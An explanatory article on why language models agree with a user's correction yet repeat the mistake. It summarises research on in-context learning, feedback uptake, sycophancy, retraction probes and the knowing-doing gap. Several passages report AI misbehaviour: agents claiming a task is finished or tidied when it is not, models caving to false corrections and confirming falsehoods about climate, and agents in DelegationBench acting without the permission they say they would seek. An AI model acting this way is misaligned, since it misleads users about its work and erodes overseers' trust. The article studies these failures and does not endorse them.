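# Why language models acknowledge a correction and then repeat the same mistake

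## What a correction does and does not change in a language model

Users can correct large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, in plain language. When a user points out a mistake, the model often agrees, restates the rule it broke and fixes the mistake. Minutes or days later, it may make the same mistake again. This is easy to see in coding agents, which let a language model edit files and run commands, because users give them one task after another and the results stay on disk.

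Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a bug in how a website displays dates. The agent writes a throwaway script to reproduce the bug, fixes it and reports that the work is done, but leaves the script, `date_test.py`, and an unneeded log file in the project folder. The programmer tells the agent to delete temporary files before finishing. The agent agrees that it should have cleaned up, and it deletes both files. She then asks for a search box. The agent adds one, reports success and leaves `search_test.py` behind.

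A correction changes only the text that the language model receives. It makes more sense to start from that fact when explaining a repeated mistake than from carelessness or an insincere apology, which the same behavior would suggest in a human colleague.

### Weights and context

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are generally longer than a letter and shorter than a word. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (Krishnamurthy, 2026) puts a typical vocabulary at 50,000 to 100,000 tokens. Given a sequence of tokens, the model calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random according to those probabilities. It adds that token to the end of the sequence and repeats the process until the reply is complete, and it cannot delete a token it has already produced.

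Krishnamurthy gives a toy example with a three-word vocabulary. After "The dog chased", the scores for "cat", "ball" and "car" are 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1. Softmax, the usual way to convert scores into probabilities, raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives 0.659, 0.242 and 0.099. "Cat" is the most likely continuation, but the model picks one of the other words about one time in three. So a model can produce a correct output on one run and a mistake on the next, even when nothing has changed.

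Those probabilities depend partly on the model's weights, the numbers (often many billions) that training sets. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer adjusts the weights until the model is good at predicting the next token across trillions of tokens of text. Post-training then adjusts them further to make the replies useful. It favours the kinds of reply that people prefer when they rank alternatives, or replies whose results a program finds correct, such as the answer to a sum.

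A language model's weights ordinarily do not change after release. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer for general readers, gives the example of a user who tells a model during a chat that it did a good job, which does not affect the weights at all. The same is true of a correction, such as a complaint about leftover files.

There are exceptions, but in none of them does the agent learn from this one programmer. Developers retrain their models, typically every few weeks or months according to Krishnamurthy. Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, does it much faster. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a process that collects billions of tokens of user interactions, turns the users' responses into a training signal and can release new weights every five hours. A complaint about temporary files would be one response among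 a great many, and any change it caused would affect everybody who uses the model. Researchers are also working on models that adjust their own weights. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, a commentary on one such system, Downes (2026) thinks the system could come to count as a turning point, because developers normally train a model and then freeze it.

The only other thing that determines the probabilities is the context, which is all the text the model receives when it produces its next output. For Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the context includes the user's instructions, the files the agent has read, its own earlier replies and some text that never appears on the user's screen.

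*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, sends the model the conversation history with every new message, because the model does not retain it between messages. The correction affects the next reply because it is in that text. It shares the context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can use in one call, with the rest of the conversation. The window commonly holds 100,000 tokens or more, and the sentence about temporary files takes up perhaps ten. When a conversation outgrows the window, the software may replace the history with a shorter summary, a step engineers call compaction.

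The correction also has no special status in the calculation. Krishnamurthy notes that once generation starts, a user's prompt is just the first part of the sequence. OpenAI's software does label each item in the prompt with a role, and Bolin lists the roles in order of priority, with the user's messages below those of the system and the developer and above the model's own. The label indicates how much weight an item should have, but the same calculation that produces everything else determines whether the item gets that weight.

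### Learning without any change in the weights

Corrections can still affect what a model does. Models are good at in-context learning, which means picking up a task from examples or instructions in the context while the weights stay fixed. A model that receives the pairs 2 → 4 and 3 → 9, followed by 5, will probably answer 25, although nobody trained it on that exercise. An instruction to delete temporary files can work the same way. It changes the text on which the model bases its next output, and so changes how likely the model is to delete them.

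Krishnamurthy calls in-context learning "ephemeral and memoryless". A correction affects the model only while its text remains in the context, and the model loses whatever it had picked up from the correction once that text is gone.

*PRECEPT* (Guo, Patir and colleagues, 2026) defines a session as one conversation with a coding agent, which may span several tasks. The date bug and the search box belong to one session if the programmer asks for both in the same conversation. If she closes the program and asks for the search box the next morning, she begins a new session, which doesn't include the earlier text unless something saved it.

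Some products offer ways to save a correction. In its documentation, Anthropic states that every Claude Code session begins with a fresh context window, into which the program loads an instruction file written by the user and notes that the agent has written for itself from the user's corrections. Anthropic advises adding a rule to the instruction file when the agent makes the same mistake a second time, but it describes both the file and the notes as context, "not enforced configuration". A saved rule is more text for the model to condition on, and it cannot block the agent from finishing with the files still in place.

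*Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) also uses persistence to distinguish a fixed system from one that learns after release. A system that only reads its input stays as its developers released it, but one that saves something to stored notes or to its weights can act differently later because of what happened earlier.

### Why the apology and the action can come apart

A chatbot only replies, but an agent also acts, and its replies and actions come from different steps. In the loop that Bolin describes, the software sends the context to the model, which produces either a message to the user or a request to use a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the software runs the command, adds the result to the context and queries the model again. This can go on for hundreds of steps within a single turn, which ends when the model produces a message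 for the user.

To delete `search_test.py`, the model must produce a delete command before its closing message. But it can write "The search box is working and I have tidied up" without having deleted the file, and that message will end the turn unless somebody has added a separate check.

A little notation makes the point exact. Write *y* for an output, *c* for the context and *θ* for the weights. The model draws its output from a probability distribution:

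*y* ~ p(*y* | *c*, *θ*)

The bar means "given". When the programmer types her correction, *c* gets longer and *θ* stays the same. The apology is a draw from p(*y* | *c*₁, *θ*), where *c*₁ ends with her complaint. Whether the model repeats the mistake in the next task depends on a draw from p(*y* | *c*₂, *θ*). *c*₂ contains the complaint, the apology and the deletion, followed by the request for a search box, several source files and command output. It probably ends with a report that the search box works.

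These are separate draws from different contexts, and they can have very different probabilities. The following numbers are invented for illustration:

| Event | Context | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The reply agrees with the complaint | The complaint has just arrived | 0.98 |
| The agent deletes the two files at issue | The complaint has just arrived | 0.95 |
| The agent cleans up after the search-box task | Same session, with the correction in the context | 0.45 |
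| The agent cleans up after the search-box task | New session, with nothing saved | 0.30 |
| The agent cleans up after the search-box task | New session, for a user who never complained | 0.30 |

The correction helped, raising the chance of a clean folder from 0.30 to 0.45. The programmer will still find leftover files after more than half of her later tasks, which is consistent with the agent agreeing with her almost every time. The figures are invented, but the last two rows would be equal in any case, because identical weights and identical contexts produce the same distribution over outputs. An agent that starts afresh with nothing saved is therefore in the same position as one that nobody ever corrected.

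Suppose the correction raised the chance of cleaning up to 0.90 on every task. If the tasks are independent, the chance that ten in a row all end with a clean folder is 0.90 to the tenth power, or about 0.35, so the user would still probably see the old mistake again within ten tasks.

The model's apology can affect its later output only as text in *c*₂, where a clear restatement of the rule may help. When a person says "you're right, I'll clean up from now on", listeners take it as evidence about the future because the speaker will remember the exchange at the next job. A model may not have the exchange available in its next task. An acknowledgement, meaning a reply in which the model agrees that it erred or restates the correct rule, shows only what the model produces straight after a complaint.

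A model can state a rule correctly and break it within the same reply. *Strange Habits of LLMs* (2026), a personal essay, describes a bug-fixing session in which ChatGPT reasoned that it should not do a certain thing, did it anyway, apologised and tried again, repeating the mistake five times. The essay attributes this to the forbidden token being so common in the training text that it remained the most likely next token even after the model had stated the rule, with each failed attempt then becoming part of the context for the next. This is one user's anecdote and the explanation is a guess, but it fits the mechanism, since stating a rule makes some continuations more likely and others less likely without removing any of them.

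### Five tests of a correction

"Did the model learn from the correction?" is therefore too loose a question. It breaks down into five narrower ones.

| Test | What the agent does if it passes |
|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | Replies that leaving the files was a mistake, or restates the rule correctly |
| Repair | Deletes `date_test.py` and the log file |
| Same session | Deletes its temporary files after the search-box task, with no reminder |
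| New session | Does the same the next morning, in a fresh conversation, with no reminder |
| Transfer | Cleans up a different kind of leftover, such as a test server it started and no longer needs |

An agent can pass some of these tests and fail others, in no fixed order. It could delete the files without expressing agreement, which passes the repair test but fails the acknowledgement test. It could also apply the rule to the test server within the session but retain nothing of it the next day.

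Repair is the easiest test to read too much into. An agent needs no general rule to delete two files that the user has just complained about, because the complaint identifies them. A single success on the later tests also proves little, because the agent in the invented table cleans up 30% of the time without any correction. The fair comparison is with an agent that never received the correction, and it can show little difference. In 26.7% of later attempts in new sessions, the coding agents that Guo and colleagues studied reintroduced a type of security flaw they had already fixed. The rate was 27.5% for agents that had never encountered the earlier failure.

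For the new-session test, *TellOnce* (2026) sets a standard that most users would probably share. Someone who has corrected a behaviour once should not have to correct it again in every new task or session. The paper also warns that remembering a correction does not guarantee that the agent will act on it. For example, `search_test.py` can end up in the folder even when the saved note is in the context.

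Transfer is the hardest test to define because someone has to decide what counts as the same error. *After the Fix* (2026) frames the practical question as whether an accepted repair improves a new case or the user must supply the lesson again. *Memory Isn't Learning* (2026), a developer's post, describes two failures, days apart, in code that Claude had written. A background process failed silently on a server, and a web page mishandled clicks. The codebases and symptoms had nothing in common, but the developer counts the failures as one mistake because in both cases the code looked right and nobody had checked what it actually did. A rule about date formats would have prevented only the first failure.

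A model can also apply a correction too broadly. The programmer said "temporary files", and an agent that took this to include every log file might delete one she had asked it to produce. To pass the transfer test, a model must apply the correction to the cases it covers and no others, which is a lot to infer from one short sentence. A correction that carries over to later, different tasks without the user repeating it is a consolidated correction, which is roughly what people mean by learning from a mistake.

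Repeated mistakes have several causes, and different causes show up on different tests. An agent that agrees with whatever a user says will pass a test of acknowledgement without having found the fault, and may then fail to fix it properly. Later in the session, the instruction may lose influence as more text follows it, or the earlier untidy work still in the context may make the model more likely to produce more. A new session may repeat the mistake because nobody saved the correction. A saved note that reads only "delete `date_test.py`" won't help the agent clean up a test server, even if the note is present in every future session.

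## Agreeing with a correction and using it on the next attempt

The programmer was right about `date_test.py`, but an agent that agrees with every complaint would have agreed with her too, so she would learn more from how it replies to a mistaken complaint.

Suppose she finds another log file in the folder and can't tell whether the agent or her own build script created it. She blames the agent, and it apologises. How far the apology should move her depends on two probabilities:

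P(agree | valid correction) and P(agree | false correction)

A model's agreement with a correction is evidence that the user was right only if the model is more likely to agree when she is right than when she is wrong.

If a user makes 100 complaints, half of them mistaken, an agent that agrees with 98% of the valid ones and 90% of the mistaken ones will agree 49 times when she is right and 45 times when she is wrong. She is therefore right in 52% of the cases where it agrees. She would have put the chance at 50% before reading the reply, so the agent's agreement gives her almost no information about whether she is right. If the agent instead agreed with only 18% of her mistaken complaints, it would agree 58 times, and she would be right in 49 of those cases (84%). A user who made only valid complaints could not distinguish the two agents, because both agree with 98% of those.

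Even the better agent has shown only that it can tell a good complaint from a bad one. It might still botch the repair.

### How readily models accept a false correction

Post-training on people's preferences pushes models towards agreement because people like models that take their side. Cheng (2025) had participants discuss a real conflict from their past with an AI model. Those who talked to a sycophantic model, which sided with them, became surer that they had been right and less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its replies higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The study concerned personal quarrels and did not train any models. But if the people who rank replies for developers share this preference, training on their rankings will reward agreement whether or not the user is right.

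Estimates of P(agree | false correction) vary widely with the task. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), asking "Are you sure?" changed 4–11% of answers, although the question contains no information about what might be wrong. When users asserted something false, models changed 15–34% of their answers. They abandoned a correct judgement for an incorrect one at rates of 13% to 27.5%. The 18% in the example above is the figure for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model.

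Models conceded much more in a test of climate knowledge that UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, and University College London published in November 2026. According to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), the researchers challenged correct answers from fifteen models, first by simply disagreeing, then by claiming expertise and finally by presenting fabricated evidence, and every model gave way. Heath (2026), in *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information*, reports that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points when users disagreed with correct statements. Heath says all the models eventually confirmed falsehoods, such as the claim that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change, but Global Issues says only some did.

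Of the correct answers that models abandoned, roughly eight in ten were abandoned at the first sign of disagreement, so the fabricated evidence accounted for few of the changes. What looks like published data at least gives a model a reason to change its answer, however bad, but a user who writes "I don't think that's right" gives none. A user with a valid correction might write the same words. A model can only tell the two cases apart by using its own knowledge of the subject, which these models had just shown they had.

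The test included only false challenges, so it measures how often the models agree with a user who is wrong. It does not show how much more often they would have agreed with a user who was right. Without that figure, nobody can say how strongly a model's agreement suggests that the user is right.

It can be hard to tell whether a model has even agreed with a correction. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) labels individual phrases in models' responses to false claims in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba, and finds that models often bury their disagreement in affirmative and indirect wording. A reply may praise the user's point and then contradict it, so counting every "you're right" as agreement will misclassify some disagreements. The structure and phrasing of the pushback were also related to how well it corrected people's beliefs, so a model can disagree with a user without correcting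 the user's belief.

### When nobody complains

Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, studied the reverse situation, where the model's answer is wrong and no user objects. They define "retraction" as a model immediately acknowledging, without being prompted, that the answer it just gave is incorrect, whether or not it then finds the right one.

To elicit retractions, the researchers needed wrong answers that the model had the knowledge to reject. They asked questions that models often get wrong, such as one asking for a politician born in New York City. If a model answered "Hillary Clinton", they asked it separately where Clinton was born. They kept the example only if the model's answers to such checking questions contradicted its original answer. Then they asked the original question again, started the model's reply with the wrong answer, and let the model continue.

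The models usually did not retract their wrong answers. On questions like the one about the politician, Llama 3.1 8B retracted 26% of its wrong answers, Olmo 2 7B 13% and Qwen 2.5 7B 11%. On a harder set, which asked for the celebrity child of a lesser-known parent, the rates were 15%, 1.5% and 3%. Of the answers the models did retract, between 77% and 99% were wrong.

Yang and Jia considered that the model might represent the answer as false internally without this showing in its output, or might process the answer as if it were true. They tested this with a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes as input the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They trained the probe to separate correct answers from incorrect ones, using question-and-answer pairs from three public datasets, half of them with wrong answers. Then they applied it to the models' own answers.

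The probe was not very good at identifying which of those answers were true, but it was considerably better at predicting which ones the model would retract. When a model let a wrong answer stand, its internal state tended to resemble its state for a correct answer, even though the same model would reject the answer if asked about it separately. Yang and Jia call the probe's reading the model's "internal belief", though the term need not mean more than a numerical pattern in that state.

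They then manipulated the pattern directly. For each layer of the network, they averaged the internal state over correct answers (*h*⁺) and over incorrect answers (*h*⁻), and took the difference:

*v* = *h*⁺ − *h*⁻

Adding a multiple of *v* at the last token of a new answer moves the model towards treating that answer as correct, and subtracting it does the opposite. All three models retracted more than 70% of the time when *v* was subtracted and almost never when it was added. This is strong evidence that the internal state plays a causal role in retraction. But the 70% is a share of all the examples, including correct answers, so the intervention made models more likely to retract without making them better at identifying which answers to retract.

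Part of the effect came from the models writing more after their answers. Without the intervention, Llama stopped right after its answer in 74% of the politician-type examples. With *v* subtracted, it stopped there in only 0.2% and otherwise added details, such as the person's birthplace, that could expose the mistake. But writing more isn't enough by itself, since Qwen hardly ever stopped after its answer even without the intervention and still retracted only 11% of its errors. Yang and Jia found that the intervention also made models attend more to the answer they had already written.

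These were small models, although the probe results held for a Llama model with 70 billion weights. The study left out reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer and often interrupt themselves with phrases like "Wait, no". Nobody corrected the models during the experiment, so it can't show how a complaint affects their internal state. Together with the climate test, the study suggests that models acknowledge errors too rarely on their own and too readily when someone objects, so an acknowledgement is a poor guide to whether the answer was wrong.

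### Ten tries with good feedback

A model's next attempt is a better test of whether it can use a correction than its agreement is. In *FEEDBACK FRICTION*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran this test under nearly ideal conditions. When a solver model gets a problem wrong, it receives feedback and tries again, up to ten times, with all its earlier answers and feedback in the context. The solver keeps any answer it gets right, so its score cannot fall.

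The experiment compared three kinds of feedback:

- a bare statement that the answer is wrong;
- a critique by the solver itself, written with the correct answer in view;
- a critique by a separate model, GPT-4.1 mini, which also saw the correct answer.

Both kinds of critique used a full worked solution when the dataset included one. The critic was told to explain which step was wrong and how to reach the right answer without revealing it, and software masked the answer if the critique included it anyway.

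For each task, Jiang and colleagues estimated a target accuracy, the score of an ideal solver that makes full use of its feedback. The target can be below 100% because some feedback was wrong or unclear. A solver that scores below the target has failed to use good feedback.

All the solvers fell short of the target. They were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking, and three Llama models, all from early 2025 or slightly earlier. Scores usually rose quickly over the first two to four tries and then flattened out. After ten tries, even the best performers were 15–25% below the target on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, and 3–8% below it on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The 2024 AIME has only 30 problems, so the AIME gap is between four and eight problems.

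Most of Claude 3.7's remaining failures happened despite good feedback. Another model, o4-mini, classified the problems that Claude had still not solved after ten tries. It attributed 63% to 100% of them, depending on the task, to Claude's failure to use clear and accurate feedback. Its classifications matched those of human annotators on 96% of a sample.

Failures on the multiple-choice questions are harder to excuse than failures on the mathematics, because a solver that knew nothing would get a four-option question right by its fourth try if it never repeated a rejected option. Jiang and colleagues found that models often kept giving their initial answers, typically one or two particular options, through several rounds of feedback that marked those answers wrong.

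They tried to prevent the repetition from outside the model. Making the solver's choice of words more random with each round barely helped, because the extra variety seldom led to the right answer. They got better results by having the solver produce 25 answers, discarding any it had already given and picking at random from the rest. This raised the scores of the two Llama 4 models on multiple-choice and other tasks, though not to the target. The gain is not really uptake, since a filter excluded the earlier wrong answers, but it does show that repetition accounts for part of the shortfall. The solver may repeat itself because the failed attempts in its context make similar answers more likely.

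Jiang and colleagues looked for other causes and mostly found none. Solvers were no more resistant on questions about well-known people and things, which presumably appear often in the training text, than on questions about obscure ones. They were also not noticeably more resistant on problems that needed more reasoning steps. Different models got stuck on different questions, so a shared set of impossible questions can't explain the resistance either.

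Jiang and colleagues also found no significant link between this resistance and confidence, measured as the average probability the model had assigned to the tokens of its first answer. That result covers only this measure of confidence. Yang and Jia found that uncertainty of roughly this sort predicted retraction much less well than their probe of the model's internal state did. A model could assign middling probabilities to its words while its internal state still indicated that the answer was correct. Jiang and colleagues did not examine internal states, and they acknowledge having no definite explanation for the resistance.

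### Feedback that clearly helps

The results of a more recent experiment are more encouraging. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had models revise flawed answers, once with a user's feedback and once without it. The revision without feedback is the control, because a model may fix a mistake when simply asked for an improved draft.

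The comparison used two kinds of data. For the synthetic set, a model took strong answers to 500 difficult prompts and planted an error in each, in four different ways. It might swap the name of one software library for another, reverse a cause and its effect, flip a logical condition, or leave out an essential detail. An example of the last is a database command that should delete only inactive users but, with its condition removed, deletes every user. The same model wrote simulated complaints at three levels of detail, saying how to fix the problem, what the problem was, or only that the answer was wrong. The natural set contained 1,000 cases of feedback from real conversations. A filter removed complaints that reflected one user's taste, such as a request for a vegan version of a pasta recipe when the original prompt hadn't asked for one.

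| Data | Model revising the answer | Issues resolved without feedback | Issues resolved with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Synthetic | Qwen3-8B | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Natural | Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% |
| Natural | Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% |

The smaller model, Qwen3-8B, gained more in every case, but it also had more left to fix. Feedback eliminated about two thirds of the synthetic errors that Gemini missed when revising without it, and about three fifths of those that Qwen missed.

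The synthetic figures are more trustworthy. A judge model decided whether each revision had dealt with the issue, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues checked a sample of its decisions by hand. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.81 for the synthetic data and only 0.24 for the natural data. They treat the natural results as an approximation. However, Gemini 3 Flash had planted the synthetic errors it was later asked to repair, which may have made them easier for it to spot.

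The study also found that an automatic judge can prefer an uncorrected answer to a corrected one. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took the cases where the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem and the one made without it had not, and asked the judge which was better overall. For Gemini's revisions, the judge chose the corrected answer only 54.6% of the time on synthetic data and 34% on natural data. For the smaller model's revisions, the figures were 80.9% and 54%. A developer who used such a judge to check whether corrections worked could conclude that user feedback was useless when it had repaired the answers.

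### Why the results differ

The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Jiang and colleagues also found that good feedback helps. Llama 4 Maverick scored 26.7 percentage points higher on AIME with GPT-4.1 mini's critiques than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. But they compared models with perfect use of the feedback, whereas Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared them with no feedback at all, so a model can improve a lot with feedback and still not use all of it.

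The tasks were very different, however. Replacing `numpy` with `pandas` in an otherwise sound answer means changing one word. A competition problem may require a new line of argument, which the solver must still find after a critique identifies the bad step. The most detailed complaints in the user-feedback study explained the fix, while Jiang and colleagues took care to hide the answer. Their solvers also saw up to nine of their own failed attempts. In the later study, the models revised an answer only once, and in the synthetic set at least, another model had written that answer. Gemini 3 Flash is also newer than any of Jiang and colleagues' solvers.

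No experiment has separated these factors, but two tasks in *Feedback Friction* suggest which matters most. Models multiplied five-digit numbers in ordinary arithmetic in one task and under the rules of hexadecimal (base 16) arithmetic in the other. With feedback, both Claude models became nearly perfect at the ordinary task, but no model got above 20% on the hexadecimal task after ten tries. The critiques were also worse on the hexadecimal task because the critic had trouble with the arithmetic, but the solvers missed even a target that allowed for this. So feedback seems to work well when it directs a model to something it can already do, and badly when the model would have to learn an unfamiliar procedure from the feedback.

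Avoiding an option that feedback has already ruled out takes no skill in science, so lack of ability can't fully explain the failure. When a model repeats such an option, it seems to have trouble letting the correction override an answer it is already inclined to give.

Deleting `date_test.py` is at the easy end of this range, so success there is weak evidence that a model can apply corrections that require an unfamiliar way of working.

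### How often users correct coding agents

Laboratory tests don't show how often models need correcting. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions that developers chose to record in more than 700 public software projects. In the Claude Code sessions, users pushed back after roughly 46% of prompts, or 50.2% if interruptions while the agent was still working are included. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns.

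"Pushback" here includes redirecting the agent, supplying something it missed, rejecting its work outright, and reporting that the result is broken. The 46% therefore includes a good deal of ordinary collaboration and doesn't measure how often agents repeat mistakes. Baumann and colleagues found that the most common type of user was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps the same goal throughout and makes a series of precise corrections. Most sessions ended reasonably well, with 87.5% scoring at least 50 out of 100 for success.

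A model assigned those labels and scores, and Baumann and colleagues warn against taking them at face value. Their sample consists of early adopters working in public, and about 16% of the sessions come from the company that makes the recording tool. The sample also misses some of the worst cases, because a user who gives up and discards the agent's work may leave no record.

Even so, users correct models often enough to notice a modest failure rate. Suppose each correction had an independent 89% chance of success, the rate Gemini 3 Flash achieved on natural feedback. A user who made five corrections in an afternoon would then have about a 44% chance of seeing at least one fail.

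In one of the recorded sessions, which scored 10 out of 100, the agent kept changing the wrong setting for an animation even after the user corrected it, and never checked its assumption before editing again. In another, the agent said it had fixed a feature, and the user replied with a screenshot showing it was still broken.

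## Stating the right action and taking a different one

If the programmer had asked her agent, just before it finished the search box, what to do with temporary files, it would very likely have said that it should delete them. It might still have left `search_test.py` in the folder. The knowing-doing gap is the difference between how often a model states or computes the right action and how often it takes that action.

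Measuring the gap requires scoring each decision twice, once for whether the model knew the right action and once for whether it took it. Knowledge is much harder to score. Researchers have accepted several kinds of evidence for it, some much weaker than others: a correct calculation, a correct diagnosis, a passing mention of the right answer, and a pattern in the model's internal state.

### Calculating the best option and picking another

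*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) uses a task called a multi-armed bandit, in which a short formula gives the right action. The player chooses among several buttons and has 50 presses to collect as much reward as possible. Each button gives random rewards around a fixed average that the player doesn't know. A greedy player keeps pressing the button with the best record so far, and so may miss a better button that gave a low reward by chance.

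The upper confidence bound rule, or UCB, deals with this by giving every button a score and pressing the one with the highest:

UCB = mean + *c* · √(ln *t* / *n*)

The mean is the button's average reward so far, *n* is the number of times the player has pressed it, and *t* is the number of presses on all buttons. The constant *c* sets how strongly the rule favours buttons it knows little about. With *c* = 1 and 20 presses so far, three buttons might score as follows:

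| Button | Presses | Mean reward | Bonus for uncertainty | UCB score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 1.05 |
| B | 4 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 1.37 |
| C | 1 | 0.3 | 1.73 | 2.03 |

The rule selects C because one press is little evidence of its true average. A greedy player would press A. An unpressed button has *n* = 0 and therefore an infinite score, so the rule selects it before the others.

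Schmied and colleagues told Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, to write down the UCB algorithm, compute the scores from the history of presses and then act on them. The model played 64 games of 50 presses. The researchers counted its working as correct if the button it scored highest really had the highest UCB score, even if it made small arithmetic errors. They classed a press as optimal if the model chose the button with the highest true UCB score, greedy if it chose the highest-scoring button among those already tried, and "other" otherwise.

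Gemma's working was correct 87% of the time. In those cases it made the greedy choice 58% of the time and the optimal choice only 21% of the time. (The paper's introduction gives 64% for the greedy share and its appendix gives 89% for correct working, but the pattern is the same.)

The 58% covers only cases where the working ranked an untried button first and Gemma pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. The best button among those tried can differ from the best button overall only while some button is still untried. In the table, all three have been tried, so pressing A would count as "other".

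For example, in one reply Gemma calculated scores of 1.17 for blue, 1.47 for green and infinity for the remaining buttons, and wrote that it would explore those remaining buttons later. It then wrote that green had the highest score and pressed green. The scores were correct, but Gemma never stated the right action. In this example at least, its mistake was to misidentify the highest score.

Schmied and colleagues then trained the two smaller Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion weights, by reinforcement learning. The models wrote out their reasoning and pressed a button, and the training made the reasoning and choices that earned more reward more likely. After training, both models lost less reward relative to the best possible play. In games with ten buttons, the smaller model also tried about 12 percentage points more of the buttons. An extra reward for pressing an untried button raised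 the share it tried from 50% to 70%.

The paper concludes that training narrowed the knowing-doing gap, but it measured the gap only for the untrained 27B model. The trained models played better, which could mean they calculated better, followed their calculations more often, or both.

The researchers also tried a much simpler change. They had the 27B model try every button once at the start, and it then played almost as well as UCB. It could choose sensibly between buttons it had information about, so its main problem was failing to try unfamiliar ones.

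### Judging an action and carrying it out

More recent models also behave differently when they handle a case than when they judge it. *DelegationBench* (2026) tests whether agents ask for permission when they should. In one version, the model sees a proposed action and judges whether to go ahead or ask first. In the other, it receives the same scenario as a task, with tools to carry it out and a way to ask. Gemini 3.6 Flash chose asking in 40.0% of the judgements but asked in only 6.7% of the tasks. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the figures were 47.5% and 4.2%.

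The two versions differ in several ways, and the paper does not identify which difference causes the drop. In the task version, the model has to construct its own action, the reply has a different format, and the text doesn't mention permission. The last difference also occurs when a user corrects an agent, since the user mentions the rule in the complaint but usually not in the next request.

*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) makes a similar comparison for moral choices. It measures a model's judgement by asking what a third person should do and letting the model reason before answering. It measures the model's action by putting the model in that person's place and requiring a single-letter answer. There is a gap when the model's judgement favoured an option that breaks no norm, but the model usually picks one that does. The model can reason first only when giving its judgement, and this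 difference could by itself produce part of a gap.

### Recognising a problem and responding badly

An agent usually has to work out its situation before it can act, so a bad result doesn't show whether it misread the situation or chose the wrong action. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) describes a test designed to separate these two errors. A model orders stock for an electronics importer over 26 simulated weeks. Six hidden conditions, such as port congestion and a supplier's health, change regardless of what the model does. The model sees only indirect signs of them, such as how long ships wait for a berth. Each week it must place an order and write down its reasons, and another model records which problems those reasons name.

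Deb and Krishnan compare the model's total cost with the costs of two programs that play the same 26 weeks. The simple program tops up the stock to a fixed level and ignores every sign of trouble. The stronger one sees exactly what the model sees, calculates how likely each hidden condition is, and chooses the order that does best across about 200 simulated futures. The skill score is:

skill = (simple program's cost − model's cost) / (simple program's cost − stronger program's cost)

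In one game the simple program spent $9,101, the stronger one $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539, which gives a skill of 0.26. A model that scores below 0 would have done better to ignore the signs altogether. Four models played 50 games each in July 2026:

| Model | Problems it named | Average skill | Correctly diagnosed weeks in which stock ran out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 26% |
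| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 34% |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 26% |

The models identified problems about equally well, usually in the week the problems began, but their costs differed greatly. The two models with negative scores identified problems slightly sooner than the others.

They also made opposite mistakes. In one game, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly diagnosed a congested port, then declined to order more because 104 units were already on their way. Those units were stuck behind the congestion, and the model had no stock left. DeepSeek-V4-Pro responded to a two-week canal closure by locking in freight rates for four weeks, flying in goods and ordering 80 more units, although it already had 117 in transit and customers were buying about 20 a week.

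The last column of the table is a poor measure of failure to act. Every model ran out of stock more often in weeks when it had diagnosed a problem than in weeks when it had missed one, probably because severe problems are easier to notice. The model might also have needed to order weeks earlier to prevent the shortage.

The skill scores are better evidence, although the stronger program has the exact probabilities with which conditions change, while the models have only a description in words. A larger problem is that a model can recognise congestion without knowing how many units to order. DeepSeek may have diagnosed the canal's condition correctly but misjudged how much to order. *STOCKTAKE* therefore shows that models often make bad decisions after correct diagnoses, but they may not have known the right decisions.

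### Mentioning the right step without choosing it

The gap looks much smaller in a medical test. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 2,005 decisions about cancer treatment. Most of the decisions came from the guidelines of a network of US cancer centres, and 419 came from published case reports. In 3.1% to 9.1% of decisions, depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned the correct next step but the model chose a different one.

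These are shares of all items, whereas Gemma's 58% is a share of the decisions for which its working was correct, so the figures can't be compared directly. Most of the errors had other causes. Qwen 3.6-Plus had the largest gap, at 9.1% of items, but that accounts for only about an eighth of the roughly 69% it didn't get fully right.

Zhang and colleagues found the largest gaps in cautious models. When a guideline allowed two or three treatments, these models often listed the right one and then asked for more information instead of choosing. But a model can include the right treatment in a list of three without being able to identify it as the best, so some of these cases may reflect a lack of knowledge.

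A small gap isn't necessarily a good sign. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the smallest gap, at 3.1%, because it committed readily. But it made unsafe or premature commitments on 20.9% of the guideline items, compared with 4.2–7.7% for the seven more cautious models.

### Telling a model where it is weak

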